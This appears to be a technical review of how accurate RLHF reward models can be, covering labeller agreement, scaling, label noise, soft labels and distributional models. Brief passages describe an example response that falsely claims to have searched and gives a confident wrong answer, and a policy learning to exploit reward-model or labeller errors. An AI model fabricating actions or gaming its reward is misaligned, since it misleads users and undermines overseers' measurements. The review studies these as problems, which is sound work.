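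In Zhu and colleagues' study of professional designers, a small network trained on the designers' own choices did about as well as a single designer at matching the majority of the five-person panel, though it could still have been far below the ceiling. The network matched the majority 61.1 percent of the time, while none of the nine ready-made systems they tested did so more than 55 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues compare the network's score with 74.1 percent for a single designer, but that figure is inflated because it counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority. The corrected figure is 60.2 percent.

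### When another model does better on the same pairs

Any accuracy a reward model achieves on unseen pairs is a lower limit on the ceiling, so we can learn about the ceiling without asking more people. If one model scores 60 percent on a test set and another scores 74, at least 14 of the first model's 40 missing points were avoidable.

*DualEval* (2026) tests two reward models, one public and one the authors' own, on response pairs from a chatbot arena where the human voter picked a clear winner.

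| Type of prompt | Pairs | Public reward model (%) | Authors' reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8 | 87.5 |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 65.5 | 71.5 |
| Generic | 376 | 59.6 | 74.2 |

The difference on generic prompts is far too large to be explained by chance, so human disagreement can't be the main reason for the public model's low score there. This assumes the better model had not trained on these votes. The Skywork reward model scored 77.3 percent on PPE's Arena votes. If its training data also contained none of the test pairs, every LLM judge that Lai and colleagues tested scored at least 7 points below what is achievable.

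Such comparisons can show that a model is below the ceiling, but not that any model has reached it, because the best available model might miss the same things as all the others.

### More data and larger models

Another way to look for avoidable errors is to check whether accuracy still rises with more training data or a larger model. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Over the full range tested, that is about 3 points from data and 11 from size.

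Bai and colleagues found roughly the same pattern in seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the data or the model grew by a given factor. The trends were more regular for models trained on helpfulness or harmlessness data alone than for models trained on a mixture, and were sometimes more complicated on summarisation data.

If accuracy is still rising at the largest model, the ceiling must be higher than that model's score. But the slope doesn't show how much higher, because the early part of the curve looks much the same whether it flattens soon or much later. At 1.8 points per doubling of parameters, accuracy would rise from 70.8 percent at 6.7 billion parameters to 80.5 percent, the highest possible ceiling for the small model's summaries, at about 280 billion. The curve would have to flatten by then, and could flatten much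 earlier.

Rising accuracy also doesn't show that the reward model is getting better at recognising good responses, because a larger model may instead be getting better at predicting the mistakes its labellers share.

### Forum votes and the limits of scale

Most preference datasets are too small to show how reward models perform when trained on much more data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, instead used votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For each question, they sampled two answers and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. This gave them about 15 million pairs. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and measured log loss on 12 test sets of three kinds.

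| Kind of test | What the reward model must do | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject well-written answers that contain planted errors, stray off topic or are incomplete | Loss fell steadily for all three models |
| Objective | Recognise correct answers in mathematics, code, science and instruction-following | Loss fell on every test for the largest model, on some for the middle one and on none for the smallest |
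| Subjective | Predict Arena votes, HelpSteer2's ratings or GPT-4's choices | Loss soon levelled off or even rose for all three models |

The last row doesn't prove that reward models had reached the ceiling on subjective preferences, because a flat curve for one series of models is weak evidence of a ceiling. The smallest model didn't improve on any of the objective tests either, and those have correct answers. The largest model did improve on them, so the smallest had reached its own limit rather than the limit of the labels.

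The curves may also be flat because the training data came from StackExchange voters, while the test labels came from other people or from GPT-4. Once a model has learned the preferences these groups share, more StackExchange votes may teach it preferences that the test labellers don't have. Wang and colleagues suspected that length and formatting were part of the problem, because their reward models favoured long and heavily formatted answers less as they trained on more data. On Arena votes, a model can become less accurate when it becomes less biased towards length.

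They checked this by fitting a regression that predicted the labels from each reward model's scores and four style features: length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. This meant a model was no longer penalized for scoring style differently from the labellers. The 72-billion-parameter model then did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on human labels, though it remained slightly worse on GPT-4's. Training on more forum data still didn't help. They call this an open question and suspect that forum voters and test labellers differ in more than style.

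The source of the training data mattered. Reward models trained from the same starting model, each on 800,000 pairs from one forum, predicted Arena votes with 62.8 percent accuracy for StackExchange, 60.2 for Quora and 55.1 for Reddit. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 62.9 percent, as high as the one trained on the whole site. Evidently, some of the qualities people like in answers about mathematics are also ones Arena's visitors like in general.

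The researchers also trained models on existing preference datasets, starting some of them from the forum-trained models. These are their accuracies on Arena votes after the style adjustment, so they are not comparable with most other published PPE scores.

| Preference data | Model size | Without forum training (%) | With forum training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 7 billion | 63.3 | 64.9 |
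| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 72 billion | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 7 billion | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 72 billion | 68.1 | 68.9 |

Every change in the table that added data or parameters raised accuracy, so even on Arena votes these models had not reached the ceiling. But the gains were small. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters added about half a point per doubling, compared with 1.8 points in OpenAI's summarisation project. The slower rise could mean the models were closer to the ceiling, or neither dataset contained much information about what Arena's visitors like.

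### Mistakes that people don't make

Some errors are easier to attribute to the model because people judging the same material make them less often. The clearest example comes from summaries that OpenAI's labellers had improved with small edits. People preferred the edited version 85.6 percent of the time and the larger reward model scored it higher 83.7 percent of the time, so on average the model was almost as good at this as a person.

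But the model is biased towards longer summaries, which the average doesn't show. When the edit had lengthened the summary, the model chose the improved version 89.2 percent of the time and people chose it 88.6 percent of the time. When the edit had shortened it, Stiennon and colleagues report 62.6 percent for the model and 76.4 percent for people. An appendix to their paper gives 66.0 and 76.2, so the gap is between 10 and 14 points. This gap has little effect on the average because only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary. The human figure already includes disagreement over how much to cut, so disagreement can't explain why the model did worse.

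Wang and colleagues show how a reward model comes to rely on length. They divided held-out forum pairs by whether voters preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Very early in training, the model was right on 82 percent of pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57 percent of pairs where the shorter one had. Longer answers win more often on the forum, so favouring them is a quick way to lower the loss. With further training, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and slowly rose on the second. The model's choices were also more strongly correlated with length than the voters' were, though this excess shrank with more data and larger models. A reward model trained on a small dataset may therefore still depend heavily on length when training ends.

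Larger models don't correct every such fault, however. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries with deliberate flaws. When they swapped the roles of the people in a story, the larger model preferred the original 97 percent of the time. When they added "What should I do?" to summaries of stories whose writers weren't asking for advice, the larger model preferred the version without it 75 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the smaller model. But when the choice was between a post's title and the same title repeated twice, the larger model chose the single title only 58 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the smaller one. People would be unlikely to split so evenly. Such summaries are rare in ordinary test data, so this weakness would barely affect the reported accuracy.

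Anthropic's reward model made a different kind of mistake on a question about how American presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a web search. In the other, it claimed to have searched and gave a detailed but false explanation, saying there were 270 electors and a candidate needed 250 of their votes. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270. The reward model scored the false explanation much higher. Bai and colleagues found three confident errors like this in their test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In all three, the assistant admitted ignorance in the better response and gave a polished but misleading answer in the worse one.

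These errors may have come partly from the labels, since a crowdworker who didn't know the number of electors might well have chosen the detailed answer too. If so, the model predicted its labellers correctly despite being wrong about elections, and its accuracy on their choices would not fall. The researchers suggest another explanation, that people had written the example, whereas the reward model had trained only on responses from language models.

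Wrong labels could also make a model look less accurate than it is. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) checked for this on RewardBench, where most labels are meant to record which answer is correct or better by design. Doctoral students in language processing judged 50 of the comparisons that the paper's ten best models most often got wrong, with three students judging each one. The paper reports 98 percent agreement, presumably between the students' majority and the benchmark's label, which would mean that the two differed on only one of the 50. With a sample this small, up to about a tenth of the labels on such comparisons could still be wrong, but most of the errors were clearly the models' own. The result doesn't apply to Arena votes, where the hardest pairs probably include many on which people are evenly divided.

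### Pairs of good responses

Reward models become less accurate when both responses are good. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on three sets of response pairs. It was 74 percent accurate on responses from their original language model, 70 percent on responses that an earlier reward model had picked by best-of-n, and 67 percent on responses from policies trained with RLHF. They used the same reward model for all three sets, so the difference must come from the pairs. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and fell further as they raised it.

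They give three reasons for this. Good responses differ in subtler ways, so comparing them takes more skill. The training data contain fewer good responses. Two good responses are also usually closer in quality than two responses picked at random.

When two responses are close in quality, people also find it harder to choose between them, which lowers the ceiling. Under the Bradley-Terry model, halving the spread of the score gaps can lower the ceiling by about ten points. A reward model could therefore lose that much accuracy while still making the best possible prediction on every pair. A lack of training examples also reduces accuracy, but more data could correct those errors. Such a shortage probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because for helpfulness the team had collected more best-of-n comparisons (52,000) than comparisons of the original model's responses (44,000).

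Selection may cause further errors. Best-of-n removes the responses that a reward model scores badly, and RLHF makes them less likely. When two responses survive this process, the differences that reward models notice most easily have already been reduced, and the remaining ones include those that they tend to miss. People might still find some of these differences obvious. (Training against a reward model can also exploit its errors, which is a separate problem.)

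A reward model's accuracy can drop because its predictions are worse or because the comparisons are harder. To separate the two, we need to know how often people agree on the same kinds of pairs. In OpenAI's summarisation project, the larger reward model's accuracy on the larger policy's summaries fell from 69.7 percent to 62.3 percent after RLHF, while agreement between labellers fell from 70.8 percent to 60.4 percent. Agreement fell at least as much as accuracy, which suggests that most of the drop in accuracy came from the summaries being harder to tell apart.

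Even on these pairs, the smaller reward model was making avoidable errors, since it scored only 57.4 percent. The larger model's room for improvement is much less clear. An agreement rate of 60.4 percent would allow a ceiling of up to 72.8 percent, but that rate has a standard error of 5.9 points. Within one standard error, the highest possible ceiling ranges from 65 to 79 percent, so the larger model could have been close to its limit or well over ten points below it.

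## Can the ceiling be raised?

The ceiling on preference accuracy rises only when the test labels become easier to predict or the predictor is given the identity of each labeler. Labels can become easier to predict if several people judge each pair or the question is narrower. A better training set or loss function can bring a reward model closer to the ceiling but can't raise it. Many of the remedies that researchers have tested change only the training, and they have usually added no more than a few points of accuracy on human choices. Some bring larger improvements in a model's probabilities, or in its ability to identify pairs on which people disagree.

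### More judgements per pair, or more pairs

A developer who can pay for 30,000 judgements could collect one for each of 30,000 pairs or three for each of 10,000. Majority voting makes each label more reliable but leaves fewer pairs to learn from. In OpenAI's summarisation project, it raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

We can estimate which matters more. A reward model learns from regularities, such as a slight tendency for answers with examples to win. If a random share f of the labels goes against the choice most people would make, any such regularity shrinks to (1 − 2f) of its full size, while the random scatter around it stays about the same. Scatter averages out with the square root of the number of labels, so n labels are worth about

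(1 − 2f)² × n

labels without errors. Suppose that 80 percent of people favour the same response on every pair. Single labels then have f = 0.2 and are worth 0.36 each, while the majority of three has f = 0.104 and is worth 0.63. Three single labels on different pairs are together worth 1.08, about 70 percent more than three labels on one pair. At the 1.1 points per doubling of data that OpenAI measured, this advantage comes to less than one point of accuracy, and it disappears if new prompts and responses are expensive.

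For a test set the balance is different, because nobody can estimate the ceiling without several judgements per pair.

### Clearer instructions and expert judges

Instructions can remove disagreement that comes from people understanding the task differently. In Stiennon and colleagues' project at OpenAI, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeller's comparisons also came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the labellers involved. The project introduced several such measures together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

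Researchers also define quality differently across projects. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites a survey that found more than 200 variations in terminology in annotators' guidelines. It also cites studies in which crowdworkers' ratings of summaries did not correlate with experts' ratings, and one in which even experts needed meetings to judge reliably. Expertise probably raises agreement most on questions of fact, such as whether a program works. The professional designers in Zhu and colleagues' study agreed on only 57.6 percent of image pairs, much less often than OpenAI's contractors did on chatbot responses.

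### Removing doubtful training labels

The evidence on filtering seems contradictory. OpenAI's labellers recorded their confidence in each choice on a nine-point scale. For each labeller, Stiennon and colleagues estimated the confidence level above which that person's choices would agree with the researchers' 80 percent of the time. Removing the less confident choices from the training data made the reward model less accurate, and removing the weaker labellers did not help. The team did apply the confidence filter to the validation data it used to choose between reward models, so it considered doubtful labels useful for training but not for measurement.

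Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 pairs from the same dataset: one with the highest agreement between people about each pair, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one chosen at random. On 1,267 other pairs, the reward model trained on the spread was the most accurate, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. Examples from the dataset help explain this. On two summaries of a post about a road trip, 22 people split 11 to 11, so their votes don't show a model which summary is better. On another pair, all 22 chose the same summary, but when the difference is that obvious there may be little left to learn. The random set had nearly the same mixture of agreement levels as the spread, so the gap between those two is weak evidence that choosing pairs deliberately helps.

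*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reversed 30 percent of the labels at random in four preference datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. The models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy, and the paper concludes that all four datasets tolerate noise very well.

A model whose best accuracy is 70 percent would fall to about 55 percent at the bottom of that range, losing most of its advantage over chance. Coin flips, which are right 50 percent of the time, would keep 71 percent of that best accuracy. But the bottom figure is an outlier from one model on Anthropic's data, and most of the others are above 90 percent. A model that kept 95 percent of its best accuracy would fall only from 70 to 66.5 percent.

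Random flips do so little damage because they rarely change which response is more popular. If a share p of people prefers A, reversing 30 percent of the labels at random changes that share to 0.3 + 0.4p. A majority of 90 percent shrinks to 66 percent and a majority of 60 percent to 54 percent, but A stays ahead. Shen and colleagues found this pattern in the models' predictions, which moved towards 50 percent instead of reversing. On one dataset, the noise reduced the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086 because the original model had been overconfident.

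A fourth experiment did find harmful labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged the models' score gaps for each pair. On about a quarter of the pairs, the response that the crowdworker had rejected scored higher on average. In one of these pairs, the worker had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on how to study for a test.

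The researchers then sorted the pairs by this average gap and trained a new model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set. Those trained on the next two tenths were about 50 percent accurate, and those trained on the remaining six were useful, although the tenth with the largest gaps did not produce the best model. When they reversed the labels in the lowest fifth, a model trained on it did about as well as one trained on ordinary data.

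The lowest fifth may reflect minority preferences rather than mistakes. If 80 percent of people preferred the same response on every pair, and everyone judged carefully, then with one label per pair about a fifth of the labels would still go against the majority. The ten models would rank many of those labels lowest, and a model trained on them alone would learn the minority's choices and score below chance. GPT-4 agreed with only 16 percent of the lowest-ranked labels in the validation data, but that may be because its preferences match the majority's.

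### Why filtering can help, harm or do nothing

These results are consistent, because whether dropping doubtful labels helps depends on how often they are right. Suppose a batch of labels matches the popular choice 80 percent of the time, which makes each label worth 0.36 by the formula above. Adding an equal batch that is right 60 percent of the time lowers the total value from 0.36 to 0.32 per original label, while adding one that is right 65 percent of the time raises it to 0.41. Dropping the second batch therefore helps only if it is right less than about 62 percent of the time. OpenAI's less confident labels were probably above that level, whereas Wang and colleagues' lowest fifth was far below it.

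The same arithmetic suggests that weighting labels by reliability will seldom make a visible difference. With ideal weights, the mixture of 80 and 65 percent labels is worth 0.45 instead of 0.41. This is like having 11 percent more data, which would add about 0.2 points of accuracy at OpenAI's rate.

Which model scores best also depends on the test labels. Wang and colleagues compared an untreated reward model with several whose training reduced the influence of doubtful labels. The untreated model reached the highest peak accuracy on the original validation labels, but it lost that lead on labels from GPT-4 and on the pairs where GPT-4 and the crowdworker agreed. The researchers attribute its lead on the original labels to fitting noise, meaning that it had learned habits the crowdworkers shared but GPT-4 did not. The untreated model also got worse if training continued after its peak, while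 the treated ones stayed stable, so stopping its training early would have captured part of the benefit of treatment.

All the models scored around 70 percent on the original labels and around 80 percent on the pairs where GPT-4 and the crowdworker agreed. The ten-point gain came from removing many of the contested pairs from the test.

Random errors and shared errors also have different effects. Shen and colleagues flipped labels without regard to the responses, so the errors cancelled out over many pairs. If many workers choose answers with dead links, more data of the same kind only strengthens the reward model's preference for such answers. Correcting these labels requires outside evidence, which Skywork AI got from its annotators and LLMs. The company gained 2.5 points on Arena votes by adding rejected pairs back with their labels reversed, though its choice of starting model made a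 bigger difference.

Filtering can also improve accuracy but make probabilities worse. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combined the verdicts of dozens of LLM judges and reward models on questions with known answers. Keeping only the most accurate judges could improve accuracy. However, after Li calibrated the combined probabilities on labelled examples, the full panel had a lower log loss than the best five judges on all four benchmarks. A judge that is right 30 percent of the time is as informative as one that is right 70 percent of the time, provided we know to reverse its verdicts. But the reported losses are surprisingly low. A loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench implies that the panel was wrong on at most about 2 percent of pairs, while o3-mini alone was wrong on 14 percent. The result needs an independent check, and it may not carry over to people, whose errors are harder to estimate because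 each person makes only a few judgements.

### Soft labels, margins and ties

Instead of removing uncertain labels, a developer can record the uncertainty. A soft label z is the share of people who prefer A, or an estimate of it, and replaces the usual 1 or 0 in the loss:

loss = −z log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − z) log σ(r(B) − r(A)).

If z is 0.75, the loss is lowest when A scores 1.1 points higher, the gap at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 75 percent chance that A is preferred. A tie has z = 0.5, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the preferred response's lead grows, so training pushes the model toward certainty.

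In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested how much detail preference labels need. They used a large reward model to assign a preference probability to each pair in a public dataset. They trained small reward models either on those exact probabilities or on labels drawn from them with five, three or two levels. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

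| Label for each pair | Llama 1B, same dataset (%) | Llama 1B, RewardBench (%) | Gemma 2B, same dataset (%) | Gemma 2B, RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Two levels | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |

Adding a middle level to the labels improved RewardBench accuracy by more than three points, while accuracy on the original dataset hardly changed. Two-level labels contain extra noise, because when one response has an 80 percent chance of being preferred, the label favors the other a fifth of the time. But all of these labels came from simulated annotators that used the scale perfectly.

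For real annotators, Liu and colleagues suggest defining "slightly better" to mean that 75 percent of people would prefer the response. Annotators would then judge what others would like instead of what they like themselves. Without such a definition, the strength of a preference can differ from the share of people who hold it. If two responses are identical except for one typo, nearly everyone might prefer the one without it, but only slightly.

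In a second experiment, the same team kept the number of training pairs fixed and replaced some of them with ties. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no steady trend as the share of ties rose from 0 to 75 percent, but the predicted probabilities improved a great deal. With no ties, the Gemma model had an average log loss of 6.5 because it was extremely overconfident. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the loss fell to 0.6. A model trained only on ties learned nothing useful, since it could fit every label by giving all responses the same score.

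An older approach to ties, the Rao-Kupper model, gives them a probability of their own. It sets the probability that A wins at

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + λ e^r(B)),

treats B in the same way, and assigns the remainder to a tie. With λ = 2 and equal scores, each of the three outcomes has a probability of one third. Liu and colleagues consider this needlessly complicated for reward models, because reinforcement learning uses only the scores and not the chance of a tie.

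Another way to use preference strength is to include a margin, m, in the loss, which becomes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m). Stronger preferences get a larger m. When the chosen answer scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training pushes harder to widen the gap. Wang and colleagues set m to the average gap from their ten models and found that this helped, although accuracy still declined late in training. Their combined method also turns the average gap into a soft label, σ(m). For the answer "That's a tough one", the average gap was −5.86, which gives a soft label of 0.003 and practically reverses the crowdworker's choice.

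When reward models are tested on human votes, soft labels seem to improve their probabilities more reliably than their accuracy. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry models on either the share of votes for each response (soft labels) or the majority's choice alone. They tested the models on PPE's Arena votes, measuring accuracy and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. With MultiPref as training data, vote shares gave 59.3 percent accuracy and a Brier score of 0.236, while majority labels gave 57.1 percent and 0.295. With HelpSteer3, vote shares gave 60.9 percent and 0.267, while majority labels gave 60.3 percent and 0.285. Three of the four models had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 they would have got by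 predicting 50 percent for every pair.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by giving two responses similar scores, so it treats a pair that leaves everyone indifferent like a pair that divides people into two passionate camps. A distributional reward model predicts a mean score μ and a spread s for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed a version in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that minimises

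loss = −log Φ((μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²)),

where Φ turns a standard normal variable into a probability. When the mean scores differ by 1 point, the predicted preference is 92 percent if both spreads are 0.5, but only 64 percent if both are 2.

Zhang and colleagues changed this model to use graded labels. If A's score exceeds B's by at least 1.5, their model predicts that the annotator will call A significantly better. A lead between 0.5 and 1.5 means slightly better, and a smaller gap in either direction means a tie. Suppose that, for each of two pairs, 60 percent of people would choose A if they had to pick one. A model that predicts only this share would make the same prediction for both.

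| Label | Mean gap 0.25, spread of the gap 1 (%) | Mean gap 0.75, spread of the gap 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 11 | 40 |
| A slightly better | 30 | 13 |
| Tie | 37 | 13 |
| B slightly better | 19 | 11 |
| B significantly better | 4 | 23 |

The first pair produces mostly mild opinions, and the second produces strong opinions on both sides. Zhang and colleagues trained models to match the mix of labels annotators gave each pair, then tested them on 500 pairs from each of two datasets. They measured accuracy and how well each model identified disputed pairs. The second measure was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random undisputed one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

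| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy (%) | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy (%) | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3 | 0.458 | 68.3 | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread, 2023 loss | 53.3 | 0.549 | 57.4 | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, graded labels | 66.4 | 0.615 | 68.4 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | n/a | n/a | 65.9 | 0.648 |

Predicting a spread of scores for each response improved the detection of disputed pairs but did not change accuracy. We should expect this, because accuracy depends only on which response has the higher mean score. Knowing that people are split 60 to 40 for strong reasons doesn't change the best guess. Detection is still weak, since an AUROC of 0.615 means that the model ranks a disputed pair and an undisputed pair in the wrong order almost 39 percent of the time.

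Even weak detection could be useful, because other evaluators miss these disputes. An LLM judge in the same study declared a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs where people disagreed (73.8 percent) as on pairs where they agreed (73.1 percent). Zhang and colleagues also used a distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public benchmark. On 21 of these, some AI systems complied and others refused, and the benchmark's LLM judge always preferred compliance. A developer who wants a cautious system could remove such prompts from the evaluation.

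Simple choices can't determine the scale of the spreads, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves the predicted probabilities the same. To fix the scale, Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for each response, recording whether its quality exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response has an 84 percent chance of passing the lower one and a 69 percent chance of passing the higher one. In a normal distribution, these chances put the mean 1 spread above the lower threshold and half a spread above the higher one. The thresholds are therefore half a spread apart. Since they are also 1 point apart, the spread is 2 and the mean is 2. Zhang and colleagues also fix the scale, but with a different method that uses fixed cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5.

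Trained on HelpSteer3, Fang and colleagues' plain mean-and-spread model matched 60.3 percent of PPE's Arena votes, no better than Bradley-Terry's 60.9. Adding the threshold labels raised this to between 61.4 and 63.0 percent, depending on the labels' source. On RewardBench, the best gain over Bradley-Terry was larger, from 79.4 percent to 83.8. But when trained on MultiPref, the version with threshold labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched 58.2 percent of Arena votes, below Bradley-Terry's 59.3.

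The threshold labels came from an existing reward model or an LLM judge, so part of the improvement may come from those stronger models' information about quality rather than from spreads. Training a Bradley-Terry model with the same outside labels would show how large that part is.

### What a single score recovers when people differ

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out what an ordinary reward model learns when its data combine people with different preferences. "Hidden context" is their term for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

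Suppose 60 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Every pair of responses appears equally often in the training data.

| | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who prefer the first (%) | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Share that the fitted scores predict (%) | 42 | 78 | 82 |

Most people prefer A to both B and C, but B has the highest average win rate. B wins 40 percent of comparisons against A and 100 percent against C, which averages to 70 percent. A averages 60 percent and C 20 percent. The fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so the reward model ranks B first.

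This happens because the loss is at its minimum only when each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. A's predicted win rates of 42 and 78 percent add up to 120, as do its actual rates of 60 and 60. A response with more predicted wins in total must have a higher score, so the scores rank the responses by total wins.

This ranking puts B above A, although only 40 percent of people prefer B, and the fitted model's accuracy averages 67 percent over the three pairs. Scores in the order A, B, C would average 73 percent, which is the ceiling for a predictor without information about who is judging. With that information, a predictor could be right every time. The ranking also depends on which other responses people compared. Without C in the data, the model would rank A first.

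Choosing B isn't necessarily bad, since everyone ranks it first or second while 40 percent rank A last. But nobody decided that the system should favour compromises. Because the labels don't record how much people care, the model can't distinguish a minority that strongly dislikes A from one that is almost indifferent.

### Telling the model who is judging

A personalised reward model takes information about the judge as an extra input, so the consistency of each person's choices sets the limit on its accuracy. Suppose that 80 percent of people prefer short answers, 20 percent prefer long ones, and everyone follows their own taste 90 percent of the time. The short answer then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of the time, which is the ceiling for a model that knows nothing about the judge. Knowing the judge's taste raises the ceiling to 90 percent.

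In this example, two people agree on 62 percent of pairs, while one person judging twice makes the same choice 82 percent of the time. The difference between those rates shows how much room there is for personalisation. In practice, that room may be small. In the small study where people repeated 68 percent of their choices, the personal ceiling was at most 80 percent. The ceiling for InstructGPT's labels could be at least as high without any knowledge of the labeller, though the tasks differ.

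The model also has to learn each person's taste from limited evidence. Suppose there are two equally common types of people with opposite tastes, and everyone follows their own taste in 90 percent of choices. Without any information about the person, a predictor is right half the time. Knowing one of the person's earlier choices raises its accuracy to 82 percent, and knowing three raises it to 88 percent. Real preferences are more complicated, and a choice between two recipes may reveal little about someone's taste in code. PPE's visitors cast fewer than three votes each on average, so that dataset is of little use to a personalised model.

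Fang and colleagues describe personalised methods that use demographic attributes, group membership or information about the individual user. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on personalised models relied on simulated disagreements, whose features and frequencies the researchers chose. Success in such a simulation shows that a method can find stable differences in taste when they exist, but not how much of the disagreement among real annotators comes from such differences.

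### Written criteria and checkable answers

A developer can also get more predictable labels by asking a narrower question. Besides choosing the better summary, OpenAI's labellers rated some summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy and coverage, with written descriptions of scores 1, 4 and 7. A summary that included even a small detail that wasn't in the post could score at most 5 for accuracy. Two people who disagree about whether accuracy matters more than coverage can still apply that rule the same way.

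Disagreement almost disappears when a question is narrow enough for a program to check the answer. Written criteria that need judgement don't always reduce disagreement as much. In HumanAgencyBench, crowdworkers agreed poorly with one another even when assessing specific kinds of support for human agency.

Higher agreement also changes what the labels measure, so a reward model trained on them may learn something different. Gooding and Mansoor compared their reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The scores of the model trained on high-agreement pairs had a correlation of 0.75 with the ratings for factual consistency, but only 0.35 with those for coherence. For the model trained on pairs with a spread of agreement levels, the correlations were 0.35 for factual consistency and 0.54 for coherence. Developers who keep only the questions on which people readily agree may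 get a reward model that is more accurate but captures less of what people want.

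## Is 70 percent accuracy enough for reinforcement learning?

A reward model that is right about 70 percent of the time is good enough to make a language model much better in people's judgment, but not good enough to train against indefinitely. How far a developer can take the training depends on three things that accuracy doesn't measure: what kind of errors the reward model makes, how strongly the training exploits them, and how often people label new responses.

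### What developers achieved with such reward models

InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4 percent of their labellers' choices. Ouyang and colleagues used them to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. Labellers preferred its responses to those of GPT-3, an ordinary language model of the same size, 85 percent of the time (± 3). The rate fell to 71 percent (± 4) when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

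The reward models don't account for all of the improvement, because OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that labellers had written. In a fairer comparison, against a model that had only this first step, labellers still preferred InstructGPT 73.4 percent of the time (± 2). On tasks where a response should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made something up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

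In OpenAI's summarisation project, an even less accurate reward model was enough. Stiennon and colleagues trained a policy with 1.3 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, which matched only 66 to 68 percent of labellers' choices between summaries from models trained without reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Part of this advantage arose because policies trained against reward models wrote longer summaries, but adjusting for length lowered their scores by about 5 points, leaving most of the improvement.

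Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred its final assistant's responses to professional writers' responses about 57 percent of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn that this may not hold for real tasks.

In all three projects, the people who judged the policies had also supplied the training data or were recruited in much the same way. If they were too easily swayed by confident wording, a policy that learned to exploit this would have done well in these tests too. Labellers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of individual labellers, but this doesn't rule out its having learned to exploit mistakes that most people make.

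### Why a weak predictor can pick good responses

A simple model shows how much improvement to expect. Suppose that each response to a prompt has a true quality, meaning how much people in general would like it, and a reward-model score. Put both on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The differences between two responses, in quality and in score, then have the same correlation, and we can write

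score difference = ρ × quality difference + √(1 − ρ²) × independent error.

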